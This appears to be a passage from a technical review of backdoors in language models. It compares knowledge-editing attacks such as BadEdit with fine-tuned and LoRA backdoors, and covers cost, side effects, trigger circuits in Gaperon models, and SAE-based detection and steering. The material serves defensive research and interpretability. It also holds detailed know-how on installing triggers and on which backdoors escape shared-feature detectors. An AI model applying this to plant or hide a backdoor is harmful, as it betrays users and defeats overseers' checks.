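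With $\eta = 1/2$, the step fits the trigger exactly, because $k^{\top}k = 2$. This is the update that ignores $C$, and it moves the output for the common key $(1,0)$ by $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Summed over the five ordinary keys, the squared disturbance is 2.5 for the gradient step and 1.6 for the edit. Further steps on the poisoned example alone would change nothing, because its error is already zero.

Clean examples would change this result. Suppose training also penalizes any movement of the five ordinary keys' outputs. At the point that the single step reached, the penalty pulls back the part of the update that reads the first dimension four times as hard as the part that reads the second, because the common key occurs four times as often. If training continues until the loss stops falling, the update becomes

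$$\Delta W = u\,\lambda k^{\top}\left(C + \lambda kk^{\top}\right)^{-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is again the weight of the poisoned example. For $\lambda = 1$ this is MEMIT's formula, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ROME's. In a single linear layer, then, clean examples do the work of $C$, and long training on the right mixture ends at the same weights as the edit.

That equivalence requires clean examples that cover all ordinary inputs. Suppose they include only the rare key $(0,1)$, as would happen if the attacker trained only on film reviews and every other task used the common key. Gradient descent from the original weights then finds an update that depends only on the key's first dimension. This update fits every poisoned and clean training example perfectly, but it also applies the backdoor's full correction to the common key.

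| Update | Trigger's match | Common key's match | Rare key's match | Total squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step on the trigger | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Full training, all ordinary keys, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Full training, all ordinary keys, $\lambda = 9$ | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 1.35 |
| Full training, rare key only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| ROME edit | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

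### How training a whole model differs

A real language model receives no target value $v$ for any layer. The loss compares only the final output with the wanted answer, and backpropagation works out, for each token $t$ and each layer, the direction $g_t$ in which a change to the layer's output would raise the loss fastest. Plain gradient descent then changes an MLP's output matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t g_t\,k_t^{\top}.$$

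Each token contributes a rank-one piece to the gradient. A batch of 32 reviews with 50 tokens each would contribute 1,600 pieces, and GPT-2 XL's output matrix has 1,600 rows, so a single step can have full rank. The pieces come from every word in the review as well as the trigger. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale each weight's update separately, so the step loses its simple outer-product form.

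Every other trainable matrix, including those in the attention heads, receives a similar update at the same time. The objective does not require the model to detect the trigger at the position of "tq", which is where BadEdit places the detection. The model could instead learn to look for "tq" from the final token, or spread the detection over many layers, and the loss would not favor one of these solutions over another.

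During fine-tuning, layers can also adapt to one another, which is impossible in ROME because it edits one layer and freezes the rest. An early layer can begin to write a faint signal for "tq" while a later layer learns to read it. Gradient descent can therefore create both the signal and the later layer's response to it, though this does not establish that it does so in practice.

LoRA limits the updates that training can make, but does not specify where in the model to make them. It usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ filled with random numbers. In the toy layer with rank 1, the first step can read the input only along the single row of $A$. If that row were $(1,0)$, the step would change the layer's output equally for the trigger and the common key. Once $B$ is no longer zero, training can turn $A$ toward a direction that separates them. An edit computes its reading direction in one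 calculation, whereas LoRA training finds it over many steps.

### Cost and damage in the BadEdit comparison

In 2024, Li and colleagues directly compared fine-tuning with BadEdit by using each to install the "tq" backdoor in GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. For fine-tuning, they trained all the weights for three epochs on 67,349 reviews, half of them poisoned. To look for side effects, they tested the models on CoQA, a conversational question-answering task unrelated to film reviews, and counted exact matches with the reference answers.

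| Model and method | Time (seconds) | GPU memory (GB) | Task examples | ASR, sentiment | CoQA exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unmodified | – | – | – | 0% | 44.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 7,780 | 60.0 | 67,349 | 99% | 31.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, edited | 120 | 10.4 | 15 | 100% | 44.3 |
| GPT-J, unmodified | – | – | – | 0% | 55.6 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 16,190 | 70.0 | 67,349 | 99.5% | 40.2 |
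| GPT-J, edited | 380 | 31.6 | 15 | 100% | 55.5 |

The edit was about 65 times faster than fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL and 43 times faster on GPT-J. Much of that gap comes from the size of the fine-tuning dataset. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on 15 examples took 200 seconds, close to the edit's 120, but the ASR was only 73.65%. Fine-tuning on 1,500 examples took half an hour and gave an ASR of 97.37%. BadEdit needs few examples of the task, but it also relies on a matrix $C$ computed from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues reused $C$ from earlier researchers, so the edit's budget doesn't include computing it.

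The damage did not grow much with the amount of data. The CoQA score fell by 25% of its original value with 15 examples, 27% with 150, 26% with 1,500 and 29% with the full set. Li and colleagues attribute the damage from full-data tuning to the more extensive updates that more data brings. The 15-example run did nearly as much damage, but it used a learning rate five times higher, so comparing the two runs does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

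The models fine-tuned on 15 examples also classified poorly. When the prompt included solved examples, GPT-2 XL's accuracy on ordinary reviews dropped from 86.12% to 52.64%, close to chance for two labels. GPT-J's ASR was 95.02% without solved examples in the prompt and zero with them. Li and colleagues suspect the models overfit the 15 examples.

Fine-tuning fewer weights helped GPT-2 XL somewhat. With the full dataset, it scored 37.9 on CoQA after fine-tuning with LWP, which in this experiment trained only the first five layers. But the cause of the damage is hard to identify because Li and colleagues compared each backdoored model with the unmodified one, not with a model fine-tuned on the same reviews without triggers. Three epochs of film reviews might harm question answering even if no example were poisoned, and the toy layer shows how training on one task can leave another unprotected.

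### LoRA and newer models

On newer models, fine-tuning can install a backdoor more reliably than knowledge editing. In *BackdoorLLM*, LoRA training with BadNets reached a 100% attack success rate on sentiment classification in all four models tested (Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct). In the same benchmark, BadEdit reached 99.54% on GPT-2 XL, but 88.57% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 60.69% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Llama-3 figure overstates the trigger's effect, since the same edited model gave the target label to 48.07% of inputs without the trigger.

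*BackdoorLLM* attributes the decline to redundancy in larger models, which makes the right key-value pairs harder to find and change. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues, who chose different layers for each model, reported an ASR of 97.55% for BadEdit on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 98.69% on the 13-billion-parameter version. *BackdoorLLM* kept BadEdit's original settings and edited models trained for chat, so either a poor choice of layers or the chat training could account for the difference between the two papers' results.

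LoRA backdoors can fail too. In *ELBA-Bench*, BadNets on Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 51.5% for sentiment, 27.38% for news topics and 7.93% for DBpedia. A model that ignored the trigger would score roughly the same, since the target class makes up about 50%, 25% and 7% of inputs in balanced datasets with two, four and 14 classes. Clean accuracy stayed above 93% on all three. Other fine-tuning attacks on the same model did much better, and ITBA reached 100% on every dataset. *BackdoorLLM* reports complete success for BadNets on the same base model and sentiment task, so the outcome must depend on details of the trigger, the prompt or the training mixture.

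The attack success rate also depends on the hidden behavior. When *BackdoorLLM* trained models to respond with a particular sentiment in open-ended text, BadNets succeeded 65% to 92.3% of the time. A trigger based on a year, such as "2024", succeeded only 5% to 13% of the time, which the benchmark attributes to numbers not being distinctive enough. Yet the year trigger reached 93.33% on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model when the hidden behavior was a fixed refusal.

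Newer evidence shows milder side effects than the 2024 results. Wang and colleagues started from models already fine-tuned on clean news articles, a control that the BadEdit comparison lacked. Poisoned training lowered accuracy on ordinary articles by 0.49 percentage points with LoRA and 0.77 with full fine-tuning, while direct edits to the same starting models lowered it by 0.19 and 0.29 points. All of these backdoors had an ASR of 100%. LoRA did not save memory at this scale, as its training run peaked at 13.43 GiB and full fine-tuning at 11.59 GiB. These accuracies cover only the news task, where the training data protected the model's behavior, so they give little information about a loss like the one on CoQA.

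Hughes and colleagues tested abilities outside the training task in six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, comparing each poisoned model with one fine-tuned on clean data. Accuracy was about the same on three benchmarks of commonsense and science questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. They conclude that simple poisoned fine-tuning does not confine its effects to triggered inputs. Their comparison excludes any damage that fine-tuning itself causes, but the CoQA comparison includes it. The large loss in GPT-2 XL may therefore come more from heavy training on one narrow task than from the backdoor.

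These results weaken the general claim that installing a backdoor by fine-tuning is resource-intensive and damages the model. The evidence for severe damage comes from two older models and from training every weight or whole layers on a single task. This limit on the evidence does not show that LoRA is harmless, because a comparison of LoRA with an edit would also need to include scores for both on unrelated tasks, relative to the unmodified model.

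### Old abilities and a new trigger

Studies of fine-tuning without backdoors often find that a model's abilities change less than its behavior suggests. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in small transformers whose abilities they could control. They built some by compiling a program directly into the weights and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter.

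In some of the fine-tuning data, the count of the new letter always exceeded the count of the old one by a fixed number $q$. A model could then get every training example right by using its old counter and adding $q$. Jain and colleagues call a small addition to an existing ability like this a wrapper. Pruning a few weights or neurons, or training a little more on the original task, often removed the wrapper and brought back the old behavior. The researchers found similar effects in language models trained on short children's stories.

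Their definition of relevance shows why a backdoor is a harder case. Fine-tuning can wrap an old ability $f$ when some function $g$ applied to $f$'s result gives the correct new answer. The ability is strongly relevant if this works for every input of the new task, and weakly relevant if it works only on the fine-tuning examples. An ability that reads sentiment and ignores odd strings returns "positive" for both a glowing review and a copy with "tq" added. Any $g$ must then give both the same answer, but the backdoor requires different ones. Sentiment reading alone is therefore not even weakly relevant to the backdoored task.

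A wrapper could still work if it combined two abilities the model had before fine-tuning. The model could already detect "tq", because the string has its own tokens, and it could already answer "Negative". It lacked a switch that lets the string override its reading of the review. Under this account, a fine-tuned backdoor mostly reuses existing abilities, and fine-tuning adds the switch.

Jain and colleagues' framework can describe a language-switching backdoor. They divide each input into an identifier, which determines the ability the model should apply, and the data to which it applies that ability. "Respond in Spanish:" is an identifier that a model learns in ordinary training, and Hughes and colleagues remark that such phrases are mechanistically much like backdoors. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples could teach the model to treat a nonsense string as another such identifier. The framework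 leaves open whether the model's processing of the string joins its processing of the ordinary phrase early, late, or not at all.

The entity-tracking study by Prakash and colleagues extends the case for reuse to a full-sized language model, but its starting point also differs from a backdoor's. Before fine-tuning, Llama-7B could already name the object in a box 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised this to 82%. They traced the gain mainly to better information about the object's position, and the circuit's overall method stayed the same under both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

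In that case, the model already had a working mechanism for fine-tuning to strengthen, whereas GPT-2 XL had no response to "tq" before the attack. The training data also differed, because none of the arithmetic examples required a new way to track objects, while every poisoned example directly trains the model to respond to a string that previously had no effect on its answer.

A meaningless trigger is often easier to install. Li and colleagues varied the trigger in BadEdit and found that, with two editing batches, the string "mb" produced 100% ASR on sentiment while "beautiful" produced 0%. With five batches, "beautiful" reached 92.31%. The researchers suggest that a common word has well-learned, varied uses that make a specific new link harder to establish. A nonsense string gives a backdoor less existing machinery to reuse, but it also has fewer existing associations that could interfere.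 These results come from edits, and fine-tuning may behave differently.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned backdoors reuse the model's existing representations on the output side. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to label code as "safe" whenever a trigger word appeared, and they report that the word also made the model label non-code content as safe. The trigger seems to have become attached to a general judgment of safety instead of a rule about code. But if the clean examples contained only code, training would not have penalized the model for applying the trigger to everything else.

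## How the trigger's signal becomes behavior in each case

A backdoored model has to recognize the trigger, carry that information through its layers and turn it into output. At each stage, the attack may add a new mechanism or use one the model already had, and a single backdoor can do both at different stages.

For an edited backdoor, part of the path from trigger to behavior is known from which weights the edit changes. The rest is inferred from how the attacker computes the value, with some support from studies that traced edited facts. For backdoors learned from data, the most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, the family of English-French models used in the two language-switching studies described earlier. Its developers, at the French research institute Inria, planted one Latin trigger to switch the output to French and another to switch it to German.

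The Gaperon triggers entered during pre-training, so they are not fine-tuned backdoors. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model that can already write in its languages, whereas a Gaperon model learned its triggers and its languages in the same training run. The researchers who traced the triggers had no clean version from before the poisoning to use as a control. Kulumba and colleagues caution that a backdoor from fine-tuning may produce a different circuit. Lasnier and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, an Alibaba model, which found that attention differed in the later layers. They object that such a comparison does not separate the trigger's path from everything else that poisoning changes.

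### Recognizing the trigger

In an edited model, every layer below the edit keeps its original weights. BadEdit changes layers 15 to 17 of GPT-2 XL, so when the model processes a review that contains "tq", the layers below layer 15 compute the same state at that token as they did before the edit. That state already contained whatever distinguishes "tq" from other words. The edit adds the direction $w$ along which the edited matrix reads the key.

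This limits which triggers an edit can recognize. The triggers that Li and colleagues propose for BadEdit include short strings and a rare phrase, "Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany". For an edit to respond to the phrase but not to its last word alone, the key at the last word must already reflect the words before it. Only the attention heads in the lower layers can supply that information, and the edit leaves them unchanged, whereas training on poisoned data can change them.

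The key must also stay similar when the surrounding words change. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compared the key at a fact's subject in an original prompt and in a rephrased one, for 500 facts. The average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, and the edit's success on rephrased questions fell too. A trigger whose key changed in this way would be easier to match in lower layers. But ROME's success on reworded prompts in GPT-2 XL peaked at layer 18, so a layer's suitability can't depend only on how stable the key is.

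To find where Gaperon recognizes its triggers, Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching on models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They took the openings of 1,000 English passages and followed each with either the real trigger or one of ten fake Latin phrases that matched its token count, both in total and word by word. They then copied internal states from real-trigger runs into fake-trigger runs and measured how much more likely the first token of a French or German continuation became. Because both runs contained Latin with matching token counts, the effect reflects the particular phrase rather than the presence of Latin.

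The trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, usually at the trigger's last token. In the 8B model it had settled by 12.5% of the depth, and in the 24B model it formed within the first four to seven layers. In the 1B model, however, the German trigger's representation first appeared at an earlier token of the phrase and moved to the last one around layer 12.

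Kulumba and colleagues traced this step in more detail for the French trigger in the 8B model, which has 32 layers. The phrase has nine tokens, three for each word. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from these tokens into the last one. The effect is spread across many heads, with no single head accounting for more than about 3% and the ten strongest together accounting for 20% to 25%.

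The order of the trigger's three words mattered little. Five of the six possible orders triggered French at least 96% of the time, and only the full reversal lowered the rate, to 69.8%. But when the researchers shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favored French, compared with 98% for the real trigger. They interpret these results to mean that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens, then pool the three words largely without regard to order. A language model assembles words from tokens in all the text it processes, so the first step may predate the poisoning, but the response to this combination of words can only have come from the poisoned text.

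The exact layers where the model seems to recognize the trigger depend on the method used to find them. Kulumba and colleagues damaged the trigger's embeddings and then restored the clean state at the last token. At layer 3, this recovered 1% of the effect when they used random noise, but 47% when they replaced the trigger's tokens with common English words. The noise ruined the input for the heads in the following layers, so it probably made recognition look later than it is. The 47% result agrees better with Lasnier and colleagues' range, which corresponds to roughly layers 2 to 4 of this model.

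### Carrying the signal forward

Once the edited MLP matches the key, it adds its value to the residual stream at the trigger's position. Attention heads above the edited layers still have their original weights, and they must carry the signal to the end of the prompt. The search for the value also leaves all weights frozen, so the value must be a vector that existing heads pick up and later layers convert into "Negative". This is an inference from the procedure, because Li and colleagues did not trace the signal through their edited models.

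The value can influence those heads because a token's vector partly determines both how strongly a head attends to the token and what information the head copies from it. The search can use both effects, so a value may draw heads toward "tq" as well as supply what they copy. If it does, concentrated attention on the trigger would not by itself show that anyone had trained the heads.

Studies of how models recall facts support the general route. In a variant of causal tracing, Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at the subject's token to their values from a noisy run, then restored clean states there. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer affected the answer, while restoring states from higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such transition. The subject's early state thus influences the answer mainly through the middle-layer MLPs,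 which are the modules an edit changes.

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) traced the effect of a ROME edit that made a model name Intel as the creator of a controller. Before the edit, one attention head in layer 15 attended to the word "controller" and passed on "controller". After the edit, it still attended to "controller" but passed on "Intel". The edit had changed the information available to the head, not the head itself. "Intel" became more likely over the layers after the edited one and was the model's top candidate by layer 15.

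The same paper installed the fact a second time by fine-tuning the MLP in the model's lowest layer. The fine-tuned MLP's output strongly promoted "Intel", and the word ranked first in the residual stream immediately, without an attention head having to extract it later. A calculated edit and a trained one can therefore produce the same answer by different internal routes. The comparison is weaker evidence about typical fine-tuned backdoors, because the researchers trained a single layer on a single fact. Both edits also spilled over, so the models tended to answer "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server.

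In the Gaperon experiments, the trigger came at the end of the prompt, so the model predicted the next word from the trigger's last token. Once the model recognized the trigger, the signal was already at the position used for that prediction. This explains part of what Kulumba and colleagues call a serial bottleneck. Replacing the state at that one position, at any of the layers they tested, removed about 95% or more of the trigger's effect. With a trigger in the middle of a sentence, as in BadEdit, the signal would need another step to reach the end of the prompt.

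Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the signal then uses the mechanism by which the model ordinarily chooses a language. Their main evidence that it does is the overlap, described earlier, between the heads that matter most for the trigger and those that matter most for ordinary language choice. The ordinary language heads were largely the same for French, German, Italian and Spanish. Since no trigger leads to Italian or Spanish, the poisoned text is unlikely to have given these heads their general role, which partly makes up for the lack of a clean model to compare against.

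They also compared a shared head's output after the trigger with its output after ordinary text. For each model size, they took the head that stood out most in both groups and used it for both French and German. They averaged its output in each context, separately for each language. The cosine similarity between the two averages was 0.37 to 0.80 in five of the six cases and 0.13 for French in the 1B model. Outputs for French and German were much less alike. Similar outputs are better evidence of reuse than a shared list of heads, because one head can do unrelated things in different contexts.

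The evidence for reuse is weakest for French. Among the five stronger cases, French in the 8B model had the lowest similarity. Removing the shared heads had a negligible effect in that model, as noted earlier, and also in the 24B model. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several redundant ways to produce it.

Kulumba and colleagues traced the same case, French in the 8B model. Their classifier missed the trigger's signal in most of the middle and later layers, although the signal was still present and necessary. They also found no MLP between recognition and the last layer that moved the signal closer to French. They conclude that the signal travels in a direction perpendicular to the model's ordinary French-English direction.

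The classifier's failure is well supported, but the geometry is less certain. Kulumba and colleagues computed the ordinary direction from 30 sentence pairs, which gave a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that in the layers where the signal seemed hidden, there was no stable direction for it to be perpendicular to.

The two studies also disagree somewhat about the heads. Lasnier and colleagues found strong French heads in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found that attention mattered most in layer 17, where it accounted for about 22% of the effect, with large variation between prompts. One layer-17 head is among those that Lasnier and colleagues found active for both triggers, but neither study established its function. One study measured the probability of a particular next token, while the other measured the balance between sets of French and English tokens.

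### Producing the output

In a model with an edited backdoor, the layers above the edit are unchanged. Copying all the internal states of a BadEdit model just after layer 17 into the original GPT-2 XL would give exactly the same output as the BadEdit model. This is certain without running the experiment, because every later weight is identical. The identical weights don't establish whether those layers process the triggered input the way they process ordinary text.

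Edited facts suggest that an inserted value can override the rest of the input. *Knowledge Circuits* describes a model edited to say that the designer Thierry Mugler's home country is China. When asked for the official currency of his home country, the model answered "China". An attention head that had extracted the currency before the edit now extracted the country. This is a failure in fact editing, because the model can no longer reason from what it has stored, but it would be useful to a backdoor attacker, who wants one answer whatever else the input contains.

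In Gaperon's 8B model, the last layer's MLP does most of the conversion of the trigger's signal into a preference for French. Restoring that MLP's output alone, while the trigger's embeddings remained damaged, recovered about 62% of the French preference. Apart from attention in layer 17, whose contribution is uncertain, no other single component had more than a third of that effect. At the last layer, the classifier again classified the state as French.

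The learned part of the backdoor may need to determine only the start of the switch to French. Once the model has written a few French words, it is continuing a French text, which it can do without a trigger. The patching experiments in both circuit studies measured only the model's preference for the next token, so they did not test how long the trigger's influence lasts.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behavior

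Circuit studies identify layers and heads, each of which carries many kinds of information at once. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller units, called features, in Gaperon's 1B and 8B models. They asked whether the features that recognize a trigger also cause the language to switch.

They first ranked SAE features by how well each separated triggered prompts from two controls: ordinary requests to translate into the target language, and random trigger-free text from the pre-training mixture. The translation requests matter because a feature that only tracks French or translation would also respond to them. The ranking used the F1 score, which is 1 when a feature fires on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

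They then tested the ten best candidates from each SAE in two ways. For ablation, they set the features to zero on 100 triggered prompts and counted how many continuations were still in the target language. For steering, they added a feature's direction to 100 English prompts without a trigger and counted how many continuations switched language. A feature counted as a detector if its F1 score was high, but as a means of control only if it passed at least one of these tests.

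The results for layer 15 of the 8B model show how separate the two roles are. Antoun and colleagues trained several SAEs at each site on text enriched with triggered examples. Each value below is the best that any of these SAEs reached, so values in the same row may come from different SAEs.

| Trigger | Site of the SAE | F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | Drop in triggered switching after ablation |
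|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

In the SAE with the strongest French results, ablating the candidate features cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and steering with one of them made the model continue 89% of clean English prompts in French. Ablation in one residual-stream SAE cut the rate of German continuations from 92% to zero.

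Attention and MLP features detected the trigger perfectly but had almost no control over the behavior. This fits the circuit studies. The trigger forms in the residual stream well before layer 15, so that layer's attention and MLP outputs may register it without adding much, and removing their contribution leaves the accumulated signal in place. The result doesn't extend to every head and MLP in the model, because Antoun and colleagues trained attention and MLP SAEs in the 8B model only at layers 15 and 26. That leaves out the early layers that assemble the trigger and the last MLP, which converts it to French.

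Suppressing the switch was much easier than inducing it. In a separate series with one residual-stream SAE per layer, steering toward French reached 54% at layer 22 of the 8B model, but steering toward German did not exceed 1% at any layer of either model. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of the training text, so a single direction may be too weak to start German from an English prompt.

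Another of their results complicates that explanation. They trained SAEs on text with all triggers removed, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. One residual-stream feature from these SAEs, again at layer 15 of the 8B model, switched the output to German on 93% of clean prompts. So the model does contain a direction that starts German, but the features selected for their response to the trigger were different from it. Recognizing the German trigger and switching to German appear to be separate in this layer, even though the trigger connects them.

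An SAE only approximates the activation it splits into features. With the trigger-free SAEs, this approximation alone cut the triggered switching rate to 16% for French and zero for German, before any feature was removed. Antoun and colleagues accept an ablation result only if the switch still works at least half the time with the SAE in place, so they could not use these SAEs to test whether the trigger depends on the features.

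At the last layer they found another kind of feature. The best French feature in the residual stream after layer 31 fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on triggered prompts, and the words it promoted were mostly common French function words. Steering with it had almost no effect, and ablating all the candidates did not lower the French rate, which was 71% before and 77% after. Antoun and colleagues regard these features as traces of a choice the model has already made. A separate attribution test ranked them among the most influential features for the French output, so an analyst who relied only on attribution would have picked them.

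The study distinguishes features that recognize the trigger, features that carry the conditional state through the residual stream, and features that reflect the selected language. Its evidence is strongest for the 8B model. The feature-level findings do not cover the 24B model, the largest Gaperon model, because its SAEs did not converge reliably. In preliminary tests, models from another family, Apertus, did not respond reliably to a trigger for German that had been included in their pre-training data. The study suggests that the 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, were too few.

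### What an edit leaves in place

An edit to a few MLP matrices adds a path from the trigger to the new answer, but it doesn't remove the paths that produced the old one. Research on edited facts shows that those older paths can still determine the output. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the ordinary question but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. In their example, a Llama 3 model edited to name Donald Trump as president instead of Joe Biden did so correctly, but reverted to Biden when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

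The tests used three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question that contains it. On the ordinary question, all three methods below gave the new answer every time. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated old answer | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
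| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |

Facts edited with two newer methods, PMET and AlphaEdit, reverted in 70% and 73% of cases after the Wikipedia summary. Xie and colleagues chose test cases that fit their definition of superficial editing, so these rates don't describe edits in general. Fine-tuned facts also reverted, though less often than those installed by ROME or MEMIT, but fine-tuning preserved far fewer unrelated facts (52% against 85% for ROME in the Wikipedia test set).

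To find the cause, Xie and colleagues converted the model's intermediate states into word probabilities, as if each layer were the last. In roughly layers 5 to 15, the opening text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, where the edit takes effect. The old answer gained the lead only later, when certain attention heads added it at the end of the prompt. Switching off the most prominent heads in the ROME-edited Llama model lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The old answer remained ahead, so these heads explain only part of the reversal.

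Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads contain the original knowledge, because when they split each head's output matrix into component directions, a few of these combine to produce the old answer far more often than the new one. But how much each direction contributes depends on the input, and the opening text supplies the old answer. The heads may therefore be copying "Joe Biden" from the prompt instead of recalling it. Testing an unedited model with a false name in the opening question could separate the two explanations. In either case, the original heads still promote the old answer after the edit, and the edited MLP has to outweigh them.

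The same competition should arise in an edited sentiment classifier. When "tq" appears in a glowing review, the original layers still process the other words, which provide evidence for "Positive". The backdoor works only if the value at "tq" outweighs that evidence at the end of the prompt. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' suggestion that solved examples in the prompt can weaken BadEdit by pushing the model toward the correct label. Similarly, safety-trained models with edited backdoors can begin to comply with a request they would normally refuse, then return to refusing partway through the answer.

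## Whether the two kinds of backdoor share internal features

Knowledge editing and fine-tuning change different weights, but the signals they create could still use the same directions in the residual stream. Mahmoud and colleagues came closest to testing this. They installed a sentiment backdoor in two copies of Qwen3-8B, one with LoRA and the other with Li and colleagues' BadEdit method, then steered both models with the same SAE features.

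### Choosing the features

Mahmoud and colleagues searched for features that many backdoors share. For each hidden behavior, they ran 100 prompts and picked out the SAE features whose activation differed most between the clean model and the backdoored one. They counted a feature as shared if it had one of the largest shifts in at least two of three source backdoors. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B cover only layers 9, 18 and 27 and have about 65,000 features each.

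Chance alone would rarely produce this recurrence. If each of the three source backdoors had a list of 100 features picked at random from 65,000, about 0.5 features would be expected to appear on two lists. But the recurrence may come from the shared training method rather than a common backdoor mechanism. Mahmoud and colleagues installed every backdoor in the study with LoRA except the edited sentiment one, which they included to test transfer beyond fine-tuning. All three source backdoors were fine-tuned, mostly with the same rank, learning rate and single pass through the data. A feature that shifts whenever the model is trained this way would also pass the selection.

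Comparing the backdoored model with a copy fine-tuned on the same clean examples but none of the poisoned ones would help to rule this out. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, subtract the clean copy's weights from the backdoored model's, which cancels much of the change that any training would cause. They repeat this for several backdoors with different triggers and outputs, and look for weight changes that recur. Mahmoud and colleagues selected their features without a clean copy, so their evidence that the features matter to backdoors comes mainly from steering.

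They steered the model by subtracting or adding a feature. Mitigation is the fall in ASR when they subtract it on triggered prompts, and induction is the share of clean prompts that show the hidden behavior when they add it. A feature that succeeds at both is a good candidate for a switch that the backdoor uses.

### One behavior, installed twice

The table gives the results for the two sentiment backdoors. F33881 and F3459 are two features in the SAE dictionaries. The mean-difference direction, a simpler alternative to an SAE feature, is one average activation subtracted from another.

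| Test on Qwen3-8B | LoRA backdoor | BadEdit backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ASR when subtracting F33881 | 96 | 42 |
| Clean prompts that show the behavior when adding F3459 | 89% | 10% |
| Clean prompts that show the behavior when adding the mean-difference direction | 61% | 20% |
| Detection by the best single SAE feature (AUROC) | 0.846 | 0.523 |
| Detection by a random forest on the SAE features (AUROC) | 0.764 | 0.523 |

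The last two rows come from a separate experiment, in which Mahmoud and colleagues used the features to distinguish triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. They trained the random forest, an ordinary classifier, on a backdoor with a different behavior and applied it unchanged. With 100 prompts of each kind, an AUROC can vary by about 0.04 in either direction by chance, so the shared features did not detect the edited backdoor.

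In their abstract, Mahmoud and colleagues state that the features generalize "across both fine-tuning and weight-editing attacks". In their appendix, they more cautiously describe the effects on the edited backdoor as weaker, infer a partial overlap, and add that weight editing may also use distinct mechanisms. The paired numbers support the appendix's account. The reported average detection score for Qwen3-8B, 0.822 for the best single features, covers only the six LoRA backdoors. Including the edited backdoor would lower it to 0.779.

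Of the three steering results, the induction rate for F3459 is the most informative about mechanism. A clean prompt contains no trigger, so the test bypasses trigger detection and depends only on how the later layers respond to the added direction. If F3459 acted through mechanisms that the original Qwen3-8B already used to produce the target label, adding it should also have worked in the edited model, because the edit leaves nearly all the weights unchanged. It worked on 10% of prompts in the edited model and 89% in the LoRA model. One explanation is that fine-tuning taught the later layers to turn this direction into the hidden behavior, or greatly strengthened a weak response. Part of the path that the fine-tuned backdoor shares with other fine-tuned backdoors would then be construction, in the terms used here. Steering the unmodified Qwen3-8B with F3459 would test this, since an induction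 rate near 10% would mean that the response came from fine-tuning.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features encode a switch between modes of behavior, and that each model's training determines what the mode contains. This fits the fact that one feature can produce different behaviors in different models. It also fits their password backdoor, in which the model withholds answers until the prompt contains a password. Adding shared features to prompts without the password could unlock the model, even though this trigger restores normal behavior instead of disrupting it. BadEdit provides no training in which a model could learn a mode, so an edited backdoor may have no general switch.

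### Other explanations for the gap

The falls of 96 and 42 points are hard to compare without the edited model's starting ASR. Mahmoud and colleagues' LoRA sentiment backdoor reached an ASR of 100% on Qwen3-8B, so a fall of 96 points removed nearly all of it. A fall of 42 points would leave most of the edited backdoor working if it started at 100%, but would remove 70% of the successes if it started at 60%. The lower starting figure is plausible, given how poorly BadEdit did on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *BackdoorLLM*. The induction rates don't have this problem, since induction doesn't use the trigger.

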